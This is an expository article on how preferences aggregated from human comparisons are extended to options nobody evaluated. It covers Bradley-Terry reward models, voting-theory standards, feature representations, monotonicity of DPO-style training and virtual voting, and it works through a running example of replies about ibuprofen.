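# Extending aggregated human preferences to options no respondent ever evaluated

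## The problem: ranking options that were never on the ballot

Preference aggregation means combining several people's preferences into one ranking for the group. Elections do this with ballots. AI developers do something similar when they ask people to compare a model's replies two at a time and then use the answers to fit a reward model, a function that gives any reply a single score. The scores then guide further training, in a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Nearly all the replies the reward model scores during this training are new, so nobody has compared them with anything. The same problem arises when a charity asks people about a few possible recipients of a donation and applies the result to others. Here an option is anything people can compare, and a respondent is a person who compares options.

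Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is safe to take with a cold remedy, and a language model writes three replies, each scored from 0 to 5 for detail and caution. Reply A has detail 4 and caution 1, reply B has 2 and 2, and reply C has 3 and 1. Three respondents, Ana, Ben and Chloe, each compare all three pairs, giving nine answers in total. Ana ranks A first, then C, then B. Ben ranks B first, then A, then C. Chloe ranks A first, then B, then C. The model then writes reply D, with detail 3 and caution 2, which none of the respondents has seen.

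The nine answers bear on D only through the features. Going from A to D gives up one point of detail for one point of caution, and going from C to B is the same trade. Suppose each respondent attaches a fixed weight to each feature, so that a reply's worth to that person is a weighted sum. Then Ben and Chloe, who chose B over C, will choose D over A, and Ana, who chose C over B, will choose A over D. A and C differ only in detail, as do D and B, so all three respondents, having chosen A over C, should also choose D over B.

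D and C are harder to rank. D has one more point of caution than C and is otherwise the same. Ben and Chloe gave up detail, which they like, to get caution, so they will prefer D. Ana's answers show only that she values detail more than caution, so she may like caution slightly or dislike it.

*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives the general form of this reasoning. If a respondent has fixed weights, their preference between two options depends only on the direction of the difference between them, and someone who prefers each of two changes also prefers any mixture of them. A few answers can therefore determine the answers to many questions that were never asked, provided that the weighted sum describes people well and uses the features they care about.

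### Fixed ballots and open-ended rewards

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine preferences, mostly starts from a fixed list of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that in the economist Kenneth Arrow's framework, the aggregation problem arises only after someone has fixed the options and the people. The encyclopedia's *Voting Methods* also begins with finite sets of voters and candidates, and on its standard ballot, voters rank every candidate. When the candidates change from one election to the next, voters fill in new ballots.

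Reward learning has no such second ballot. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) treats this as the main difference between the two settings: classical rules receive preferences over all the relevant candidates, while a reward model receives preferences over relatively few and has to generalize to the rest through their features. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) describes the task in election terms as rating both the current candidates and any who might ever stand.

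Arrow's classical condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives requires a group's ranking of two options to depend only on people's preferences between those two. No respondent evaluated D, so any ranking of it departs from this condition by relying entirely on preferences between other options.

New replies are only part of what a reward model has to cope with. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, distinguish three directions of generalization:

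- from the replies that people evaluated to unseen replies, as with D;
- from the prompts in the data to unseen prompts, such as a question about a tenancy agreement, where Ben may care much less about caution;
- from the sampled respondents to a wider population, which may contain few people like Ana.

Prompts are even harder to list than replies. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) points out that preferences over replies depend on the question, and that nobody can list all the contexts. It adds that data sets usually omit respondents' identities, so the record of one person's views may consist of a single answer.

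Statistical learning theory partly justifies extending aggregated preferences to new people and new issues. *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) treats the data as a random sample of person-issue pairs. For yes-or-no issues, it bounds the gap between an aggregate's average agreement with the sampled answers and its average agreement with the whole population. To keep that gap below ε with high probability, the number of answers must grow roughly as V/ε², where V is the VC dimension of the family of possible aggregates. This is the largest number of issues on which the family can produce every pattern of verdicts. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many answers, and a more flexible family needs more still. The bound covers only averages over issues drawn in the same way as the sample, so it does not limit the error on one particular pair or on a reply chosen for having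 the highest score.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every option x has a score r(x), and that the chance of a respondent preferring x to y depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Equal scores give a chance of one half. A lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. To fit the scores, a developer looks for the r that makes the observed answers most probable, which is the same as minimizing the loss

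L(r) = sum over all answers of log(1 + exp(−(r(preferred option) − r(other option))))

An answer adds little to the loss when the preferred option is well ahead, and adds more and more as it falls behind.

We can fit a linear reward, a weighted sum of detail and caution, to Ana, Ben and Chloe's answers. The loss is 9 × log 2, or 6.24, when both weights are zero, and falls to its minimum of 4.24 when the weights are about 2.29 for detail and 3.44 for caution. With these weights, A scores 12.6, B 11.5, C 10.3 and D 13.7. D, the new reply, scores highest. It leads A by 1.145, so the predicted chance that a respondent prefers D to A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.145)), or 0.76.

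Two of the three respondents would actually prefer D, a share of 0.67. The fit overestimates this share because A's lead over B and B's lead over C must add up to A's lead over C, which three unanimous answers push upwards. A single score also cannot represent Ana's disagreeing with the others on principle. Halpern and colleagues object to treating conflicting answers as noise around one shared truth, because when people really disagree, fitting the scores also means deciding whose view prevails.

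### Borda count, unanimity and majorities

What kind of decision it is becomes clearer next to the rules and requirements of voting theory.

The Borda count gives an option one point for each option that a respondent ranks below it, and adds up the points. Over the three original replies, A gets 2 from Ana, 1 from Ben and 2 from Chloe, which makes 5. B gets 3 and C gets 1. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that Bradley-Terry fitting reproduces this order when every option has a free score of its own, the data are unlimited and all pairs are equally likely to come up. But with free scores, any score for D would fit equally well, because D appears in no term of the loss. Computing scores from features makes it possible to score D, but it also ties the options' scores together, so the Borda result no longer holds in general.

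Unanimity, or Pareto optimality, requires the aggregate to rank one option above another whenever every respondent does. Among A, B and C, it applies only to A and C, because all three respondents prefer A to C. Every standard voting method meets this weak requirement in the classical setting, but Ge and colleagues proved that a linear reward fitted in the usual way can violate it.

Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority verdicts on each pair together form a ranking, the aggregate must be that ranking. Here majorities prefer A to B by two to one, A to C by three to none and B to C by two to one, so a consistent rule must return A, B, C. The Borda count gives the same ranking here, but it does not always do so. If three respondents rank A, B, C and two rank B, C, A, majorities still put A ahead of both B and C by three to two, but the Borda count puts B first with 7 points,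 followed by A with 6 and C with 2. The dispute over whether A or B should win in such cases goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda in the eighteenth century, and it remains open.

Majority verdicts do not always form a ranking. Suppose Ana had ranked the replies A, B, C, Ben B, C, A, and Chloe C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This majority cycle arises even though each person's ranking is coherent. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same proportions to show why no reward can fit such a cycle. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a lead of log 2, about 0.69. The three leads around the cycle would have to sum to 3 × log 2, or 2.08, but score differences around any closed loop sum to zero. The best fit gives all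 three replies the same score. Better features do not solve this problem, and because a reward model always returns a ranking, perhaps with ties, its output cannot show that a cycle exists among new options.

### What counts as a faithful extension

Someone who extends an aggregate to D has to say what a correct result would be. At least three standards are in use.

Under the vote standard, the extension should match the result that a stated voting rule would give if respondents had compared the new option with the others. Virtual voting aims at this directly by predicting each respondent's ranking and applying the rule to the predictions.

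The unanimity standard requires only that the aggregate respect every unanimous preference, including those on pairs that nobody compared. Hollender and Kraiczy define it over all possible differences in features, whether or not the data contain them. Dai and Fleisig also extend it to respondents outside the sample and add a margin so that trivial preferences need not count.

The welfare standard ranks options by their average (or, equivalently, total) value to respondents, so strength of preference matters.

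To compare the three, suppose the true weights on detail and caution are 0.9 and 0.1 for Ana, 0.3 and 0.7 for Ben, and 0.4 and 0.6 for Chloe. These weights reproduce all nine answers and give each reply the following worth.

| Reply | Detail | Caution | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 7.8 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
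| D | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 7.6 |

A vote puts D above A, by two to one in a straight majority and by 8 points to 6 in a Borda count over all four replies. Welfare puts A above D, because Ana loses 0.8 in moving from A to D, while Ben and Chloe gain only 0.4 and 0.2. Unanimity allows either order. It would even allow an aggregate that copied Ana's weights, since Ana shares any preference that everyone holds. Both other standards imply unanimity, so it is a minimum requirement that cannot decide between them.

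Terms borrowed from voting theory can hide the difference. Condorcet consistency was originally a majority requirement, but Dai and Fleisig's version averages respondents' scores instead of counting how many respondents prefer each option. On these numbers, it therefore requires A above D, the same order that welfare gives.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more consequential case. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. This majority mildly prefers not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The minority who need the information lose far more than the majority gains.

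Comparisons alone cannot settle such cases. If Ana's weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, all nine of her group's answers stay the same, and so would every answer about D, but the totals become 6.9 for A and 7.3 for D, so welfare now favours D. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that receives only comparisons pooled from different people, however many, can always recover the order of average welfare. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the lost welfare by distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable welfare and the welfare a method delivers. With ordinary votes over m options, this ratio grows at least as fast as the square root of m, even for randomised rules. Noisy answers help, because under the Bradley-Terry model people answer more consistently when their preference is stronger. Many such answers from one person would reveal how much each option is worth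 to that person, up to a constant. Halpern and colleagues report that even one noisy answer from each of many people limits distortion, with bounds that depend on how closely answers track strength of preference and not on the number of options. Arrow raised an older objection when he doubted that adding one person's utility to another's made any sense.

The vote and unanimity standards are practical because one can check them by showing respondents the new option. They also define failure plainly as a reversal, in which the learned aggregate ranks two options opposite to how respondents rank them, or would if asked. A reversal is most serious when respondents are unanimous, and when they are divided, one has to specify which voting rule to use for the comparison. The fitted reward's choice of D over A lowers total welfare, but it is not a reversal because most respondents would also choose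 D.

A reward with weight 2 on detail and −1 on caution does produce reversals. It scores A at 7, C at 5, D at 4 and B at 2. That order matches all of Ana's answers and the one unanimous preference in the data, A over C. It ranks C above B, against a two-to-one majority, but this error is visible in the answers already collected. It also ranks C above D, although Ana, Ben and Chloe would all choose D, and that error can be found only by asking them.

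## Describing options so that answers carry over to new ones

Reply D could be ranked mainly because the replies had scores for detail and caution. If the replies were known only by name, Ana's ranking (A, then C, then B) would be consistent with placing D above A, between A and C, between C and B, or below B. Asking Ana more about A, B and C would not help, because she has already ranked them completely. Ten new replies could be added to her ranking in 13!/3! ways, just over a billion.

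Edward Szpilrajn proved in 1930 that every partial order extends to a complete ranking, even with infinitely many options. A partial order is a set of comparisons that is transitive and free of cycles but may leave some pairs unranked. Each option in an unranked pair is above the other in at least one of the possible complete rankings. A new option is unranked against every old one, so a ranking of the old options cannot rule out any position for it, whichever voting rule produced that ranking. Narrowing down the new option's position requires assuming a connection between the options.

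### What finite data can recover

A modest assumption is that people treat similar options similarly. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, worked out how far it goes. They imagine an experimenter, Alice, who offers a subject, Bob, one pair of options after another and wants to learn Bob's preferences over all options, including those Bob never meets. They prove that any preferences that fit Bob's choices approach Bob's true preferences as the choices accumulate, under three main conditions:

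- Every preference that Alice considers is continuous and locally strict. Continuity means that if Bob strictly prefers x to y, Bob also prefers options very close to x to options very close to y. Local strictness rules out whole regions of indifference.
- The class of preferences that Alice considers is closed, so a sequence of preferences in the class cannot converge to one outside it.
- The tested options come arbitrarily close to every option, and Bob eventually compares every pair of them.

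The proof fails without the second condition. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, Bob prefers larger numbers, and Alice has tested many of them but never 0 itself. Consider the hypothesis that value is 1 at the number 0, falls to 0 at some tiny number 1/k, and then rises steadily back to 1. If 1/k is smaller than every number Alice has tested, the hypothesis fits all of Bob's choices, but it rates 0, his least preferred option, as highly as 1, his most preferred. Testing smaller numbers does not remove the problem, because a larger k restores the fit. Chambers and colleagues show that, similarly, in any experiment some locally strict preferences can fit every answer perfectly and still converge to indifference among all options. A perfect fit to the collected comparisons is therefore weak evidence about new options unless something restricts the class of models.

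Real answers also contain mistakes. If Bob chooses the better option more than half the time on every pair, the preference that contradicts the fewest answers still converges to the true one, and Alice doesn't need to know how often Bob makes mistakes. For a class with finite VC dimension, the number of answers needed grows at most as (1/r²) × log(1/δ). Here δ is the chance of failure that Alice accepts, and r is the smallest amount by which the true preference outperforms any unacceptably wrong one in predicting Bob's choices.

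Bob could also represent a group of people. If each answer comes from a randomly drawn respondent, the "true preference" on each pair can be the majority's preference. These preferences may form cycles, because the proofs do not require transitivity. If the majority's preferences satisfy the same conditions, the theorem would let us recover them on untested pairs. A reward model could not represent any cycles in these preferences.

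The third condition cannot be met for language model replies because nobody can sample all possible replies densely. Chambers and colleagues point out that, for general classes of preferences, knowing someone's preferences outside an untested region does not reveal their preferences inside it.

Scores are harder to recover than rankings. *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) shows that even when a preference has only one representation of a given form, scores fitted to ever larger data sets may converge to the wrong one. The paper addresses this by requiring an objective direction of improvement. For bets whose payoffs depend on events, this means that everyone should prefer a bet that pays more in every event. With that restriction, data that recover the preferences also recover the scores for many standard models of choice under uncertainty. The features used here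 to describe replies about ibuprofen have no such direction, because more detail is not better for every reader and Ana may dislike caution.

### Which new comparisons the answers settle

Linearity is a much stronger assumption than continuity, but a linear reward can be fitted with far fewer answers. Each comparison reduces to the difference between the two options' feature lists. Ana's choice of A over C is a vote for the change (+1, 0), meaning one more point of detail and the same caution. The choice of C over B is a vote for (+1, −1).

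Write w for a respondent's weights and w·x for the weighted sum of a change x. The rule about mixtures of preferred changes, which comes from Hollender and Kraiczy, then takes one line. If w·x and w·y are both positive,

w·(λx + μy) = λ(w·x) + μ(w·y) > 0

for any λ and μ that are at least zero and not both zero. These combinations form a cone, which with two features is a wedge of directions starting from a point.

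If neither a change nor its reverse lies inside the cone, the answers don't settle whether the change is preferred, because some weights that fit all the answers favour it and others that fit equally well oppose it. This follows from Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities. A computer can check whether a change lies inside the cone, for any number of features, by solving a small linear programme.

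Ana's wedge runs from (+1, 0) to (+1, −1), an angle of 45 degrees. She would reject the opposite changes, so her three answers settle a quarter of all directions. Ben's wedge, from (+1, 0) to (−2, +1), spans 153 degrees and settles 85 percent of them, and Chloe's, from (+2, −1) to (−1, +1), spans 162 degrees and settles 90 percent. All three people compared the same pairs, but Chloe's answers show that a point of caution is worth between one and two points of detail to her, while Ana's show only that it is worth less than one to her, and possibly less than nothing.

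The table shows this applied to four new replies, each compared with reply A (detail 4, caution 1). Reply G contains little more than "ask a pharmacist".

| New reply | Detail | Caution | Change from A | Ana prefers | Ben prefers | Chloe prefers | Majority prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 2 | (−1, +1) | A | D | D | D |
| E | 5 | 1 | (+1, 0) | E | E | E | E |
| F | 4 | 2 | (0, +1) | open | F | F | F |
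| G | 0 | 4 | (−4, +3) | A | G | open | open |

A majority favours F because Ben and Chloe both do, although Ana's preference is undetermined. Ana and Ben disagree on G, so Chloe's preference decides the majority. G has four fewer points of detail than A and three more points of caution, so Chloe would prefer it only if she values a point of caution more than 4/3 points of detail. The nine answers don't establish whether she does, so any ranking of G against A based on them is a guess about her preference.

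In this example, the majority agrees with Chloe on every possible pair of options. All three respondents value detail, and Chloe's relative weight on caution lies between Ana's and Ben's, so at least one of Ana and Ben always agrees with Chloe. Other groups can have majority cycles, in which majorities favour two changes but reject their combination, so a majority's preferences may not form a cone.

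An example with only two features also makes the method look stronger than it usually is, because a language-model embedding may have thousands. If a respondent has answered k questions, the cone lies in a space of at most k dimensions, so nearly every new comparison falls outside it when k is much smaller than the number of features. After a single answer, the cone contains only that change and its multiples. With so few answers, a reward model still scores every new reply, but its predictions depend on answers pooled from other people and on defaults in the fitting method, such as a penalty on large weights.

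### Coarse features and fine features

Adding features limits how far the answers carry over to new replies, but leaving features out can make different replies look identical, and replies with identical features must receive identical scores. Dong and colleagues study cases between these extremes. They return to the cycle of two-thirds majorities among three replies and give the replies two yes-or-no features, with values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

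A reward that uses only the first feature gives the first and third replies the same score, so it predicts an even split between them, even though two-thirds prefer the third. Adding the second feature lets the reward score them differently, but it must then fit the whole cycle of preferences, which no set of scores can do.

To measure the two problems, Dong and colleagues begin with the excess loss, the loss above that of a forecaster who knows the true share on every pair. Let p be the share of respondents who prefer one option to another, p′ the average of p over all pairs with the same features, and q the share that the reward predicts. The excess loss then splits exactly:

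excess loss = average of D(p, p′) + average of D(p′, q)

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D measures the extra loss from predicting q when the truth is p. The first average is the embedding loss, which comes from merging options that people tell apart. The second is the agreement cost, which comes from forcing the remaining shares into a single score.

In the example, D(2/3, 1/2) is 0.057. If we draw two replies at random with replacement, we draw the same reply twice a third of the time, which adds no loss, so the average is 0.038. With the first feature alone, p′ is one half for every pair and the best reward scores all three replies equally, so the whole 0.038 is embedding loss. With both features, p′ equals p, but the best reward still scores all three replies equally, so the whole 0.038 is agreement cost.

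For other cases, Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) × P

Here e is the average squared gap between p and p′. P is a weighted probability that three randomly drawn options form a majority cycle in which every majority exceeds one half by at least δ. The weight is at most 1/4 and shrinks as the majorities become more lopsided. ℓ = log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)) is the score lead that gives a majority of one half plus δ. The bound applies to rewards whose predicted majorities are no more lopsided than p′.

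If each new set of features keeps all the distinctions that the previous set made, e cannot rise. But once e is small enough, cycles among the true shares reappear among the values of p′, which keeps P from falling below a certain level. Dong and colleagues conclude that both the smallest and the largest representations can be suboptimal.

However, without the restriction on predicted majorities, adding features cannot raise the lowest achievable excess loss, because a reward can ignore the extra features and copy any reward that the smaller set allowed. The bound can mislead here. In the three-reply example, with δ at 1/6, it is 0.037 for the first feature alone and 0.012 for both features, while the actual loss is 0.038 in each case. Finer features make it clear that a loss that seemed to come from poor description comes from disagreement. This is useful to know because more features can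 reduce loss from poor description but not from disagreement. It is not a reason to prefer a coarse description.

The same caution applies to the experiments. Dong and colleagues used synthetic data and three collections of human judgments: joke ratings (Jester), rankings of types of sushi (Sushi), and comparisons of chatbot dialogues (MT-Bench). Pretrained sentence encoders turned the text into embeddings of varying dimension. On every data set, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose as the dimension grew, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension.

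Extra features cannot worsen the best possible fit, so that intermediate minimum probably comes from how the researchers obtained the scores. For the reward models, they gave each group of options with the same features one score and fitted the scores by gradient descent. For direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, they kept the language model fixed and averaged its implied rewards within each group, without refitting anything. They calculated the losses on the full data sets, so the results show how well the scores fit options that people had compared, but not which dimension would best predict preferences over unseen options.

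Merging does more damage when people's preferences change abruptly between similar replies. Suppose each respondent's valuations of any two replies differ by at most L × (distance)^α, with α between 0 and 1, and the features merge only replies within a distance ε of each other. Then e is at most L²ε^(2α)/4. When α is 1, halving ε cuts this limit to a quarter. But for replies about medicines, L may be very large. "It is safe" and "it is not safe" differ by one word, so they are close in edit distance, but any description that merges them will be useless.

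Training the features and the scores together may not find a good compromise. Dong and colleagues analyse a loop in which a model fits a reward, produces high-scoring replies more often, and then learns from comparisons of the new mix. Neither the embedding error nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall. Each changes according to whether the reward favours the replies where that problem is worst. The loop can settle only when the reward is constant on the data, and so no longer ranks anything. In a synthetic run of ten rounds, the total excess loss and the embedding error both grew, while the agreement cost rose or fell depending on the dimension.

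### When an answer for an option lowers its score

When options share features, an answer may also fail to change scores as the respondent would expect. Saying that A is better than B should raise A's score and lower B's. In *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025) call a learning method monotone if it always does this, and show that even methods with simple linear rewards may not be monotone.

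In one example, two options have features (1, 0) and (2, 0). These could be two replies, where the first feature counts points of detail and the second measures caution. Someone prefers the first reply. Fitting the model to this preference lowers the weight on detail, which lowers the score of both replies. A third option with features (0, 1) keeps its score because it has no detail, so the preferred reply's score falls relative to an option that the person never evaluated.

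This follows from the linear assumption. Someone with fixed weights who prefers one point of detail to two must dislike detail, and so would like a reply with no detail even more. If that seems absurd, the mistake is probably assuming that each point of detail is worth the same. People may want some detail but not too much, and a weighted sum of these two features cannot represent that.

The effect also appears in the ibuprofen example. Suppose a fourth person joins Ana, Ben and Chloe and gives one answer, choosing B over A. Refitting the linear reward changes the weights from 2.29 to 1.83 for detail and from 3.44 to 3.25 for caution, with these results:

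| Reply | Score before | Score after | Lead over B before | Lead over B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.6 | 10.6 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| B | 11.5 | 10.2 | – | – |
| C | 10.3 | 8.7 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| D | 13.7 | 12.0 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| G | 13.7 | 13.0 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

B's score fell after an answer in its favour. The drop alone means little, because all five scores fell and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the differences between them. B gained on A, C and D but lost ground to G, the reply that says little more than "ask a pharmacist". G had been level with D and now leads it by 1.0. The fourth person compared two fairly informative replies, and the resulting change in the reward favoured an almost empty one.

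Three properties are worth distinguishing. The weakest is that an answer favoring A over B never reduces A's lead over B. The second, stronger property is that such an answer never reduces A's lead over any other option. The third, which is the monotonicity that Fageot and colleagues study, is that the answer never reduces A's own score, which also depends on where the features place the zero point.

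### Generalizing without losing monotonicity

A Bradley-Terry model that gives each option its own free score and penalizes large scores is monotone, but it cannot generalize to unseen options because the penalty sets all their scores to zero.

Fageot and colleagues extend this model in two ways. Scores may depend on features, and a second penalty draws together the scores of options that the developer has marked as similar. The method minimizes the usual loss on the answers plus

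(1/2σ²) × (sum of squared weights) + ½ × (sum over pairs of s(a,b) × (score of a − score of b)²)

where s(a,b) is the chosen similarity between a and b, and a smaller σ makes the first penalty stronger. They call the second penalty a diffusion prior, because scores spread between similar options much as heat spreads between connected objects.

The simplest case keeps a free score for each option. If nobody has compared D, the penalties alone determine its score:

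score of D = (sum of s(D,b) × score of b) / (1/σ² + sum of s(D,b))

If σ is 1 and D has a similarity of 1 to each of two options that score 3 and 6, D gets (3 + 6)/3 = 3, which is their average of 4.5 pulled towards zero. Stronger similarities bring D's score closer to the average. This version is monotone and can score new options, but everything it infers about D depends on similarities that someone had to choose beforehand.

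With features, monotonicity needs a further condition. Fageot and colleagues take the table of dot products between the options' feature lists, add a positive number λ to each diagonal entry, and invert the result. If, for every such λ, the inverse has no positive entries off the diagonal and a positive sum in every row, they call the features a diffusion embedding. They prove that the method is then monotone for any choice of similarities.

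Sorting options into separate classes meets this condition. If the options are YouTube videos and the classes are channels, each video's score can combine a channel score with an adjustment of its own, so what people's answers revealed about a channel also applies to its new videos. But combining two classifications that overlap, as channel and topic might, can break monotonicity even when each preserves it alone. Fageot and colleagues show this in an example with five options.

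The features of two options are safe exactly when they are identical or their dot product is no larger than the smaller of their squared lengths. Replies A and B fail this test because their dot product is 4 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 10, while B's squared length is 2² + 2² = 8. With no earlier data, an answer preferring B to A would therefore lower B's score.

A developer can always repair the features for a given set of similarities by adding a free score for each option and shrinking the shared features enough. But shrinking them weakens generalization, because an answer about one option then has less effect on the scores of others.

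Random features show how demanding the condition is. Fageot and colleagues generated 1 to 15 features per option for 2 to 15 options. Safe sets were common when features outnumbered options and rare when options greatly outnumbered features. Adding free scores made safe sets much more common. With language models, options greatly outnumber features, because there are vastly more possible replies than the thousands of features in even a large embedding.

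The researchers also tested accuracy on synthetic data. With 25 options and 500 comparisons, a model with both features and free scores had lower error than a model with only one. In a second test, with 20 options in 10 classes, using the classes greatly reduced the comparisons needed for a given accuracy. Both tests favoured the new method, because the researchers generated the true scores from the same kind of model that they fitted. In the first test, each option appeared in about 40 comparisons, so the result mostly shows better estimates for options already in the data.

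### What survives in language models

Language models are not linear, and their behaviour in training is less predictable. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, used DPO to train six Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a public data set of preferences. After each training step, they checked how the scores of the preferred and rejected replies had changed. The preferred reply's score sometimes fell, and the rejected reply's sometimes rose. Base models followed the expected pattern more often than models already tuned to follow instructions, although the difference was not robust.

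This works much like the two-option test above. A training step on one comparison moves the model's parameters in the direction that widens the preferred reply's lead. If the two replies' scores depend on the parameters in much the same way, as they might when the replies are worded similarly, that step can lower both scores, as long as the rejected reply's score falls further.

The lead itself is safer. Bareilles and colleagues prove that DPO and many related methods have a property they call local pairwise monotonicity. Suppose training has reached a strict minimum of the loss, and one adds an answer for reply y over reply z with a very small weight ε. To a first approximation, y's lead over z changes by

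ε × c × gᵀH⁻¹g

where g describes how the lead responds to each parameter, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and c is a positive number that measures how strongly the new answer pulls. If H is positive definite, this quantity is positive whenever g is not zero, so the lead grows. For a linear reward with a convex loss and a suitable penalty on the weights, the lead never shrinks, however many such answers one adds.

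Some training losses lack even this property. One variant, IPO, pulls the preferred reply's lead towards 1, so if the lead is already above 1, another answer favouring that reply can reduce it.

The stronger properties are unlikely to hold for language models. To guarantee that y's own score rises, Bareilles and colleagues need a matrix with a row and a column for every possible reply, in which no entry exceeds the diagonal entry of its row. They consider this very unlikely in practice because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with reply length. The remaining guarantee covers only the two replies in the added comparison. In the ibuprofen example, it would ensure that B's score rises relative to A's, but it would not cover G.

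## Predicting each person's vote or modelling the group

Fitting one reward model to all nine answers from Ana, Ben and Chloe combines their preferences before the model scores any new reply. Virtual voting, also called virtual democracy, instead fits a separate model to each person and combines only the rankings those models predict.

Perfectly predicting each person's ranking and then holding a vote can give a different result from averaging their weights first. If each person's model recovers the weights assumed earlier, the predicted rankings are A, D, C, B for Ana, D, B, A, C for Ben, and D, A, B, C for Chloe, so D wins the vote. Averaging the weights first gives 0.53 for detail and 0.47 for caution, and A then beats D by 2.60 to 2.53. The results differ without any prediction error because averaging the weights follows the welfare standard, while virtual voting follows whatever voting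 rule the developer picks.

Virtual voting needs far more data from each person than a merged model, which can work with one answer per person. Ana's three answers settled only a quarter of the comparisons she might face, even though her replies had just two features. Virtual voting also takes more computation, since every person's model (which could be anything from a weighted sum to a language model) has to rank every new option. But separate models show the developer who disagrees, for example that Ana would object to D. The developer can also try another voting rule or give some people more votes without refitting anything.

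### The Moral Machine system

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, modelled each person individually and then merged the models. Their data came from Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which of two groups it should spare. The data set holds 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each. Each outcome has 23 features: whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, the number of victims of each of 20 kinds (such as girls, female doctors and dogs), and the total number of victims.

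The system works in four steps:

1. Data collection: people compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Learning: the system fits a set of weights w to each person's answers. It uses the Thurstone-Mosteller model, a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model, in which the worth of an option x to a person varies randomly around w·x. The chance of preferring x to y is Φ(w·x − w·y), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve.
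3. Summarization: the system averages all 1.3 million sets of weights into one.
4. Aggregation: when a dilemma arises, the system scores the available outcomes with the averaged weights and chooses the highest.

The third step turns a virtual vote into a model of the group. Noothigattu and colleagues included it because a car in an emergency has a split second to decide, too little time to consult millions of models. That reason is weaker when there are only two outcomes, because scoring both with every person's weights takes about 60 million multiplications, which an ordinary processor can do in a fraction of a second. Computing time becomes a serious problem with many options or with embeddings of thousands of features.

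The lack of data is a bigger problem, because 14 answers cannot determine 23 weights. Unless some of a person's comparisons largely repeat others, many different sets of weights predict every answer correctly, and scaling up any of these sets improves the fit further. The weights in the second step then grow without bound unless a penalty or early stopping limits them.

In simulations with 20 voters, 10 features and 5 options, the learned models produced the same Borda winner as the true models 84.3 percent of the time after 30 comparisons per voter, and 92.4 percent after 100. With 20 features, these figures fell to 74.6 and 88.2 percent. Moral Machine has more than 20 features and fewer answers per person. Noothigattu and colleagues couldn't run this test on the real data, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million people would have chosen collectively. They expect much of the noise to cancel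 out in the later steps. That is plausible for careless answers, but averaging cannot remove errors that many of the models share.

A compromise is to assume that everyone's weights come from a common distribution, so that other people's answers help to estimate Ana's weights. Noothigattu and colleagues report that Richard Kim and colleagues, in a later study of the Moral Machine data, predicted comparisons more accurately this way. But the method hides some disagreement, because wherever Ana's own answers provide little information, her predicted vote moves towards what other people think.

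### When the choice of voting rule stops mattering

Because a self-driving car could face endlessly many situations, Noothigattu and colleagues use what they call a permutation process, which assigns a probability to every possible ranking of any finite set of options. The process is consistent if dropping an option from the set leaves the probabilities for ranking the others unchanged. One consistent process is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which draws a random worth for each option and sorts the options by it. If we read each probability as the share of voters who hold that ranking, we can apply any voting rule to those shares.

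Different rules can pick different winners, but they agree when one option is ahead in a sufficiently strong sense. Option A *swap-dominates* option B if every ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. Suppose Ana ranked the three original replies A > C > B, Ben ranked them B > A > C, and Chloe ranked them A > B > C. Exchanging A and B in Chloe's ranking gives Ben's, and one person holds each. Exchanging them in Ana's gives B > C > A, which nobody holds. The two remaining rankings put C first, and nobody holds either, so A swap-dominates B. The same check shows that A and B both swap-dominate C.

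Noothigattu and colleagues prove that an option that swap-dominates all the others wins or ties for the win under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all options alike and never penalizes an option for moving up in someone's ranking. Suppose A swap-dominates the others, but such a rule elects B and rejects A. Each ranking with A above B is at least as common as the same ranking with A and B exchanged. Exchanging A and B in the surplus rankings only moves B up and A down, so B must still win and A must still lose. But the new votes are the old ones with A and B exchanged throughout, so a rule that treats options alike must now elect A, which is a contradiction.

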